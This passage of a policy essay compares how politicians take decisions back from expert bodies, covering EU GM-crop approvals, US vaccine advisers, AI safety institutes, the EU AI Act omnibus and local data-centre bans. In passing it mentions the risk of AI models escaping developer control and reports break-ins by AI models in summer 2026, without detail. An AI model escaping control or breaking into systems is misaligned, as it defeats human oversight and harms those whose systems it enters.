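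AI looks more like the Schengen crisis than the euro crisis because the harm from failing to agree is harder to estimate. A catastrophe might harm the United States and China far more than any agreement would, but neither knows how likely one is, and each may believe that it can protect itself by staying ahead. During the euro crisis, governments could see almost daily from rising interest rates what delay was costing them. No market puts a comparable price on the risk that an AI model will escape its developer's control. AI also has no equivalent of the European Central Bank, which could act while governments argued. A binding agreement would probably need an incident that hurt both countries, or evidence of danger that scientists in both accepted.

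## How politicians take decisions back from expert bodies

The European Central Bank could act during the euro crisis partly because EU treaties protect its independence. Few expert bodies have protection that strong. Politicians who delegate a decision can usually take it back, often without repealing the law that delegated it.

Suppose a law bans the release of any frontier model until an agency has tested it and a minister has approved it. A minister who dislikes the agency's findings has at least six options.

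| Form of retreat | What the minister does | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding advice | Approves a model that failed, or bans one that passed | US advice on COVID-19 vaccines, 2025 |
| Refusing to decide | Leaves the application unanswered | EU approval of modified crops, from 1998 |
| Returning powers to lower levels | Lets each region decide for itself | EU directive on modified crops, 2015 |
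| Replacing the experts | Dismisses the agency's scientists and appoints others | US vaccine committee, 2025 |
| Changing the mandate | Tells the agency to stop testing for some dangers | US and UK AI institutes, 2025 |
| Delaying the rules | Postpones the start of testing | EU "digital omnibus", 2026 |

When politicians refuse to decide, the effect depends on what the law allows in the meantime. European law keeps a genetically modified crop off the market until someone approves it, so deadlock has kept crops out. Almost all AI law lets a company release a model unless an official steps in, so deadlock would allow the release to go ahead.

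### How the EU approves modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops have DNA that scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example to help the plant survive a weedkiller. Under EU laws from 2001 and 2003, a company needs authorisation before it can sell or grow one. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) describes the procedure. An expert agency, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), assesses the risks to health and the environment with help from national scientific bodies. The Commission then drafts a decision, which it must justify mainly by the scientific assessment.

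National representatives vote on the draft, and vote again in an appeal committee if they can't settle it. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant at least 55% of EU countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that, the result counts as "no opinion" and the Commission has to make the decision itself within a reasonable time.

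In most fields, EU governments rarely fail to reach a result. EU standing committees voted 1,946 times in 2012, and only 82 votes (about 4%) ended in no opinion. But every vote on GM products under the 2003 law up to 2015 ended in no opinion.

### The halt in approvals

The dispute is older than EFSA. In 1998 EU governments approved an insect-resistant maize called MON810 by 10 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. After October of that year, the EU approved no new GM crop or food for more than five years. Europeans had good reason to distrust official assurances about food, because in 1996 the British government, which had long insisted that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle.

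In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals of GM products until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. Nobody formally adopted a moratorium, but Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, describe the halt in approvals as a political decision by governments. Some countries also banned individual GM crops that the EU had already approved.

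The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that the EU had a moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) products. American industry groups put the cost to exporters at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The EU denied that it had a moratorium, but the WTO's panel found that one had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003, according to a WTO summary (2006). It had caused "undue delay" for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also ruled that nine bans by six countries were not based on risk assessments, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*.

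The complainants' victory was limited. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe, and it rejected their claim that the general moratorium broke the rules on scientific risk assessment. It treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure, so it could fault the governments only for delay. The national bans were easier to challenge because each contradicted an assessment EU scientists had already made. Howse and Horn add that some of these bans involved a serious second look at the science, even if public distrust had prompted them.

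### Deadlock despite favourable science

By the time of the 2006 ruling, the EU had passed its stricter laws and resumed approvals, beginning with a type of sweetcorn in May 2004. The five governments had got the rules they asked for, but opposition in the votes on growing GM crops increased.

| Vote on cultivation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MON810 maize, 1998 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
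| Amflora potato, 2007 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 1507 maize and Bt11 maize, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 1507 maize, 2014 | 5 | 19 | 4 |

The developer of 1507 maize, a genetically modified (GM) crop, applied in 2001 for approval to grow it in the EU, and the European Food Safety Authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, but they could not reject the maize because too few large countries were among them. The Commission still had not approved it by April 2015. MON810 was then the only GM crop that EU farmers could legally grow, and it covered about 1.5% of the EU's maize land, nearly all of it in Spain.

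The Commission was much more willing to approve GM products for import as food and animal feed. Governments deadlocked on these votes too, but more of them usually voted for approval than against. European farmers relied on imported soya, most of it GM, to feed their animals. Food made from GM crops needs a label, but meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed do not. Shoppers could therefore avoid GM food but rarely noticed the use of GM feed, and most of the trade took place in what Culpepper would call quiet politics.

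Public opposition explains the European deadlock over GM approvals better than the alternatives do. Biotechnology companies wanted approvals, so their lobbying cannot be the cause, although some retailers and livestock producers made money from selling GM-free food. The deadlock also lasted through many changes of government, so the views of any one government don't explain it. Competition between states favoured approval, since the United States was trying to open the European market.

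### National bans and what EFSA kept

A directive adopted in 2015 let each government restrict or ban the growing of a GM crop that the EU had approved. The government must give reasons, such as its farming policy or plans for land use, that are separate from the risks EFSA assesses. For crops already approved or awaiting approval, governments could at first ask the company to leave their territory out, without giving reasons. By October 2015, 17 countries had done so for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom had done so for part of theirs (Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom).

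EFSA still does the scientific assessment of each crop for the whole EU, and a company still cannot sell a crop without it. But EFSA lost much of its influence over what farmers grow, because a favourable opinion no longer means the crop can be grown on most of Europe's farmland.

The directive may also have protected EFSA's scientists. Before 2015, a government that wanted to ban a GM crop had to claim new evidence of danger, which meant disputing EFSA's findings. Afterwards it could say that it did not want the crop and leave the assessment of risk to EFSA.

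This arrangement proved hard to extend. In 2014, shortly before becoming Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker said the Commission should not take a decision unless a majority of countries had encouraged it to, according to Greenpeace's *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame*. In April 2015 the Commission proposed letting governments ban GM food and feed too. The European Parliament rejected the proposal that October by 577 votes to 75, partly because members feared that national bans would bring back border checks inside the single market.

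An AI model can cross borders, as soya does, whereas a maize field stays in one country. A country that banned a dangerous model could still suffer a cyberattack by someone using it elsewhere. Returning powers to lower levels would therefore work better for AI in local schools or police forces than for catastrophic risks.

### Gene editing and the limits of an old rule

Newer techniques such as gene editing can change a plant's DNA at chosen points without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made this way, even where the change could have occurred naturally. A law shaped by the public dispute of the 1990s therefore applied to a technology that barely existed during that dispute.

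On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a law on plants produced with new genomic techniques, which it hopes will make European farming more competitive and resilient (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding, and they will face roughly the same rules as ordinary crops (Lithuanian Ministry of Environment, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026). Governments may still ban the growing of category 2 plants (ISAAA, *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). The rules should apply from 2028.

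Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, regards the law as deregulation for the vast majority of the new plants. The law is certainly less strict, but it may also be more precise, because officials will look at a plant's final genetic characteristics instead of the method that produced them (Fresh Produce Consortium, *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques*, 2026). This correction came 25 years after the 2001 law. An AI law that defined dangerous models by today's training methods could become outdated much sooner and be just as hard to amend.

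### Replacing the vaccine advisers

European governments ignored EFSA's opinions but left its scientists in place. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, went further. In May 2025 he changed the government's advice on COVID-19 vaccines for children and pregnant women without the usual expert process. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and chose their replacements.

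The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Its recommendations affect what insurers pay for once the CDC adopts them. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme for children covers, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

Medical Economics (2026) reports that Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine committee weakened the recommendation on COVID-19 vaccines and voted to limit hepatitis B vaccination at birth. The hepatitis B vote brought into the dispute a vaccine that health boards had once kept out of party politics. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, without a vote by the new committee.

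The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the January cut, all the new committee's votes and the appointments of 13 members. The law requires advisory committees to be balanced, but Murphy concluded that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government appealed only the ruling on the appointments. At a hearing in October, some of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained why he could block the appointments.

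The ruling restored the old recommendations but not the old committee. The committee had too few members left to meet and had cancelled two meetings by early October. The government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said the paralysis had left nobody to consider earlier measles vaccination during an outbreak. Medical societies published their own advice, but one of their leaders called this a "Band-Aid" because the societies lacked the committee's resources.

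Kennedy's department also changed its advisers' duties. A new charter in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. In July the department told a second vaccine committee, which had no members left, to consider alternatives such as dietary supplements, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). Courts can stop a minister from appointing unsuitable people to a committee, but it is much harder for them to make the minister run it well.

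A change of government is the main explanation here. Kennedy ran for president in 2024 with strong support from vaccine sceptics, then endorsed Trump, who put him in charge of the health department. An organised minority gained power through an election that was mostly about other things. In March, CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy* mentioned reports that the administration wanted Kennedy to concentrate on other issues, which suggests the vaccine changes were not winning votes.

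### The end of Biden's order

The vaccine committee had existed since 1964, and laws on its membership and procedures gave paediatricians legal grounds to defend it in court. Biden's 2023 order on AI had a much weaker legal basis. Its reporting requirement relied on a defence production law and applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump returned to office.

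Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. He did not need to show that the reports it required from AI developers were useless or that its computing threshold for reporting was wrong. Three days later, he signed a new order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to suspend or change any action that hindered American leadership in AI.

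The change of government almost fully explains the revocation of Biden's order, because the Republican platform had promised it. Some technology investors had also opposed the order, so lobbying probably helped get that promise into the platform. There is little sign of widespread public opposition to safety testing. The technical work partly survived, since California later put the order's computing threshold in a statute, which a new governor could not simply revoke.

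### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name in June. Rachovitsa argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that both now focus only on security risks, meaning mainly threats from hostile people. The British institute removed references to "societal impacts" from its public material. American officials told scientists working with the US institute to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they expected of members.

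The change affected work on severe harm less than the institutes' names suggest. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are security risks, and both institutes continued to work on them. Rachovitsa's claim is also too strong for Britain, where the institute launched a £15 million project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. Work on bias and discrimination suffered more. International cooperation also suffered, because the United States did not take part in the second and third joint testing exercises of the network of national institutes.

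In the United States, the new mandate followed a change of government, whereas Britain's came from a government already in office. Labour had won the election on a manifesto promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and it renamed the institute seven months later. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the government had still not proposed a bill, and that the technology secretary had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one.

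British voters had not asked for this. Parker's organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, surveyed 1,928 adults in late 2025 and found that 89% wanted AI products kept back until companies had proved them safe, even if this slowed things down. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. The institute favours regulation, and its safety question was easy to agree with. However, the other question mentioned a drawback of strict rules, falling behind other countries, and most people still did not choose lighter ones.

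Competition between states fits the British case best. Rachovitsa thinks Britain was aligning itself with American priorities. Britain renamed its institute days after both countries refused to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Britain therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Washington and with American developers, whose voluntary cooperation its institute needs to test their models. Industry pressure is hard to separate from this incentive. In Parker's survey, 84% of people worried that the government would put technology companies before the public.

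### Washington against the states

Unlike Europe's 2015 directive, which moved power down to national governments, Trump's order of December 2025 tried to move power from the American states to the federal government, although Congress had passed no general AI safety law to replace theirs. The order called for lawsuits against the states and told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that the department considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also asked for a draft federal law that would override many state rules but spare others, including those on child safety.

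A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on the courts, Congress and how much the threats deter state legislators. The threats did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later that month or Illinois from passing a stricter law in 2026. They may have discouraged bills elsewhere, but that is much harder to observe.

Industry lobbying explains the order's timing better than election results do. Trump had already been president for almost 11 months, several Republican governors opposed preemption, and public pressure was against it. Developers and investors wanted a single national set of rules. The Senate had removed a similar moratorium from a budget bill in July, and an order avoided another such vote. The order also gave David Sacks, himself a technology investor, a part in choosing which laws to challenge.

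Trump justified the order by arguing that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with other countries over AI. Lobbyists used the same argument, so its popularity does not show that competition was the real reason for the order. A government worried only about conflicting rules could have proposed a national standard as strict as California's. The administration instead tried to remove state rules before there was anything to replace them, which suggests that it also wanted less regulation.

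### Europe's digital omnibus

The EU delayed parts of its AI Act before they took effect. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several technology laws. The Council gave final approval to the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The AI part came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the original rules would have applied.

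The Act's "high-risk" category covers uses of AI such as hiring, credit assessment and policing (National Law Review). The table takes its dates for these systems from Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) and its dates for marking AI-generated content from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Final date |
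|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The omnibus was hardly a retreat on frontier AI safety. It gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU withdrew no rule already in force and added two prohibited practices. People whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job or a loan lost more, because they will wait another 16 months for protection.

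In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European firms, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, had called for a two-year pause. European leaders were also worried about falling behind the United States and China. The Parliament elected in 2024 was further to the right than the one before, so it was easier to find a majority for lighter rules. But the same Commission president had overseen both the original Act and the omnibus.

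Part of the reason was technical. The bodies writing the detailed standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies faced a deadline without knowing exactly how to meet it. The omnibus aimed to reduce the burden on business and address acknowledged problems in applying the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The EU needed some delay to its high-risk rules because standards were missing, but the length of the delay owes more to politics. The Commission had proposed starting the rules soon after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. In negotiations, the Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner.

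### Why public backlash explains so little

European opposition to GM crops is a good example of simple backlash, in which experts make a rule, the public turns against it, and politicians take the decision back. The retreats on AI do not fit this pattern, because majorities in the United States and Britain wanted more regulation while their governments were doing less.

The retreats also came close together under very different political systems. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) found that the United States, the EU and China all softened their approach to AI after 2024, putting innovation ahead of precaution. China has no competitive elections, so its shift did not come from angry voters or a new party in power. Competition between states can explain it, since each government feared that the others would gain from its caution.

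However, a shared investment boom could have had the same effect. Mark and Morison report that private investment in AI reached a record of more than $252 billion in 2024, which gave companies more money for lobbying and governments more to lose. Their study relies on documents they selected for prominence, ends in early 2025 and focuses on automated decisions by public bodies, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier models. The softening was also uneven. California, New York and Illinois passed new safety laws during the same period, perhaps because state governments do not see winning a race with China as their job.

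Public opinion was weak enough that few voters would punish a politician for loosening the rules, which gave party leaders, companies and worries about rivals more influence. Timing may also have helped the omnibus pass, since the Council approved it just before the summer's break-ins by AI models became public. If a government proposes delaying frontier rules in 2027, the public will have heard far more about what the models can do, so that will better test whether public attention protects expert regulation.

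## How public concern moves to targets other than catastrophic risk

Public attention can protect a safety rule only if it is focused on the risk that the rule covers. In 2026 Americans acted on much of their worry about AI by opposing data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Residents mostly objected to the electricity bills, water use and noise. Voting against a data centre for these reasons does little to help an agency find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

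### How one risk becomes the one everybody talks about

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well for car accidents and badly for disasters that have never happened. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a community can magnify this habit through an availability cascade, in which each public mention of a risk makes it seem more plausible, so more people mention it.

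People join a cascade for two reasons. Some know little about the risk and adopt the beliefs of those who seem worried, which is often sensible. Others privately doubt the alarm but keep quiet or repeat it, because disagreeing would make them look callous. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These include campaigners, and also companies that publicise a few enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

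Small differences at the start can decide whether a cascade happens. Suppose a town has 100 residents. One will complain about a waste site unprompted, a second will complain after hearing one complaint, a third after hearing two, and so on. Eventually all 100 complain. If the second resident moves away and nobody replaces her, only the first complains and the town seems content, although the risk from the site has not changed.

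Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. In 1978 local newspapers reported residents' fears of illness, and Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organising protests. The state agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 a study of chromosome damage leaked to the press before peer review, and President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

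Later studies discredited the chromosome findings, and Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved a significant danger to residents. Their example looks somewhat weaker now, because research published in 2011 found that more children than expected were born prematurely in the area before the evacuation. Still, by 1987 Americans ranked hazardous waste sites above every other environmental problem, including indoor air pollution, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to clean them up.

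A catastrophe caused by AI is hard to picture because there has not been one, whereas people can see and hear a data centre and attend planning meetings about it. The break-ins by AI models in summer 2026 gave people some examples of dangerous behaviour, but few voters could see any effect where they lived.

### Does this dismiss the public's judgement?

An expert can dismiss any popular fear by calling it a cascade. Some risk researchers reply that experts and ordinary people have "rival rationalities", and that ordinary people consider more than the number of deaths. Kuran and Sunstein accept much of this. They write that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal power plants, a government need not regulate bicycles first. People may reasonably care more about a risk that others impose on them than about one they choose.

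Kuran and Sunstein reply that such judgements deserve weight when people hold them on reflection and with roughly accurate facts. Residents who know how little a waste site threatens their health and still want it gone are making a choice about values. If they want it gone because they believe a discredited study, their government should correct the mistake. Kuran and Sunstein also think cascades can do good by getting people to voice concerns they had kept to themselves. For example, someone bothered by second-hand smoke may say nothing for years for fear of seeming petulant, until a campaign makes it normal to complain.

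In practice, it is harder to separate people's values from their factual mistakes. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that risk regulation also endorses some contested visions of society over others, and that expert cost-benefit analysis does not account for this. A resident may be wrong about how much water a data centre uses and still have a fair objection to a distant company deciding the town's future.

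Data centres do make noise, and some residents may pay more for electricity because of them, so opposition to them is not necessarily a harmful cascade. People can be right about these local harms while a larger harm elsewhere gets less attention.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is one of the few cases where researchers have quantified the harm from such a shift in attention. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

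Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors out of service. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical experts, found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. An ethics commission appointed by Merkel recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

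*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, estimated the cost of the first reactor closures. The economists used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. Burning coal releases fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, and the 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. It put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from those deaths. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with deaths still the largest part.

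These figures depend on what would have happened without the closures. Defenders of the phase-out point out that Germany's renewable output grew by more between 2010 and 2022 than its nuclear output fell, so wind and solar seem to have filled the gap. Jarvis and his co-authors assumed that renewables would have grown anyway, in which case they could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. Subsidies for wind and solar did begin long before Fukushima. But if closing reactors also strengthened political support for renewables, the estimate is too high.

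The estimate also depends on which law is used as the baseline. It is larger against the 2010 extension than against the 2002 law, under which several of the reactors would have closed within a few years even without Fukushima. The value of a lower risk of a nuclear accident is also uncertain, but Jarvis and his co-authors concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate that risk greatly for the benefits to exceed the costs.

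The objections could shrink the estimate a good deal, but they hardly remove the harm in the early years. Germany could shut a reactor in a day, while building enough wind farms to replace it took years. The phase-out was strict, was adopted quickly and outlasted Merkel's government, but it reduced a risk people had seen on television partly by increasing one that killed people without making the news.

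### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They favoured tighter limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). The table groups the results.

| What voters did | Measures | States |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
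| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning, local votes or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards building | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
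| Rejected a requirement to review projects | 1 | North Dakota |

The 40 victories overstate the legal effect, because nine of the measures were non-binding. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and a town usually gets such a measure only after residents have organised. But support for restrictions extended beyond those towns, as 71% of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

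*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that several cities acted within days of the election. Boise, Idaho, imposed a moratorium on very large data centres on 10 November, although no company had applied to build one there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its existing moratorium to the end of June 2027. Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, were also working on rules, but both had imposed their moratoriums before the election. The vote sped up a movement that was already well under way. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later.

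States have moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it (Rockefeller Institute, 2026). New York became the first state with a moratorium in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused projects needing more than 50 megawatts while officials studied their effects on the electricity grid, water, air quality and climate goals. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres. By December a stricter New York bill was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

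Hochul had also signed the RAISE Act but did not present the data center moratorium as part of the same effort. According to *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026), she argued that progress should not bring higher utility bills, water shortages or noise.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

A federal bill from March 2026 did connect data centres with catastrophic risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Sanders later went further and proposed banning superintelligence.

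The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling, whether or not they run AI.

The pause would end only after Congress had passed certain laws and expressly lifted it. One requirement is that the federal government approve AI products before release. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, and keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Towns could approve or reject each data centre, and the jobs would have to be union jobs.

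The bill's provision for approval before release would be stricter than anything in California's SB 53, but it leaves nearly all the details to later laws. It doesn't specify which agency would test models, how it would test them, or what level of risk would justify a refusal. The bill does list 11 subjects for quarterly reports on each data centre, including cooling chemicals, noise and wages, but none of them concerns the capabilities of the models inside.

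Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill's vagueness has therefore done no direct harm so far, though it may affect what voters think a safety law is.

### What these limits do to catastrophic risk

Limits on data centres could slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, because developers need computing power to train and run stronger models. How much depends on how many projects the limits stop and what else is improving. A rough formula is:

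effective computing power = hardware × efficiency of the software

As an invented example, suppose hardware and software efficiency each double every year, so effective computing power quadruples. A national ban that froze hardware would leave only the doubling from software, and developers would need two years to make the progress they would otherwise have made in one.

Local bans have a much smaller effect. Suppose the country has 100 units of hardware and companies plan to add 100 more this year. If local bans stop a tenth of the planned addition, the total reaches 190 instead of 200. At the same rates of growth, developers make up that loss in about two weeks.

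Even that assumes the blocked projects aren't built elsewhere. After Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June with about 86% of the vote, some builders began changing their investment plans, according to CoStar, a property information company. If a company builds the same centre in the next county, the ban has moved the noise without reducing the catastrophic risk. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A researcher could follow each cancelled project for two years and check whether the same developer added similar capacity elsewhere.

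Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated that data centres could move abroad, so their bill would ban exports of AI chips and computers for data centres in countries without comparable laws. The ban would be difficult to enforce and would not stop a country that made its own chips, but a town council cannot restrict exports at all.

Scarcer hardware might also change what developers do with the machines they have. A company short of computing power could postpone training its next model, which would give evaluators more time to catch up. It could also serve fewer customers and keep more machines for its own research, where outsiders see less of what the models do.

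None of the 41 ballot measures changed how anyone tests a model. A developer can use a data centre that is too small to fall under a 25-megawatt ban, or one that opened last year, to run a model that gives expert help with a virus. The measures are very imprecise rules about catastrophe, which most of their supporters did not intend them to be, though they may regulate noise, land and electricity quite precisely.

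### Leicht's case against high salience

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects this shift whenever AI becomes a big political issue. On this view, public attention adds political force but reduces precision. Politicians who notice that voters care about AI will connect it to arguments they already make, about corporations, child safety or the cost of living. Support for AI rules then depends more on the state of the economy and other public moods than on how dangerous the models are.

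Leicht thinks this is a fair exchange for some policies. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs could never pass without public attention. Attention is also effective for blocking proposals, because people who want different policies can all oppose the same one, as they did with the moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks frontier safety is different because a badly designed rule may be worse than none. It might, for example, encourage developers to keep their strongest models inside the company, or lock today's technical details into law. Leicht would rather have specialists and industry reach a compromise before the public gets involved.

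Leicht's argument depends on at least three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

There is good evidence that politicians attach AI to their existing causes. Sanders's bill, for example, includes union jobs and the future of humanity in the same list of conditions. The evidence for the claim about volatility is weaker. Attention to AI jumped in summer 2026, but Quinnipiac's polls showed no matching rise in pessimism about it. A better test would compare support for AI safety rules with unemployment and inflation over several years.

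It is harder to judge whether an imprecise safety rule is worse than none. A law that sets a testing margin slightly too high still catches the most dangerous models, but one that drives research out of sight may do harm. An imprecise ban on releasing models could therefore plausibly be worse than no rule, but this is much less plausible for a duty to report incidents. Public attention also doesn't always lead to bad drafting. The dispute over California's SB 1047 ended in a veto, but it also led to an expert report and then to SB 53.

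The weakest premise in Leicht's argument is that quiet compromise is available. Leicht admits that safety advocates will seek attention if companies oppose every rule, and urges companies to compromise for that reason. But the industry's largest super PAC spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, and the moratorium on state AI laws passed the House when few people were paying attention. Legislators have more freedom to write a precise rule when an issue gets little public attention, but they also have no particular reason to do so.

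### The case for campaigning on everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also accept that warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect industry to get its way without public pressure, so they want campaigners to begin with harms that people already care about.

Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 60% worried about its effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The researchers suggest that many people see AI as one part of a system that already treats them badly.

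They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important.

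Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons, which may matter for a safety bill that needs Republican votes.

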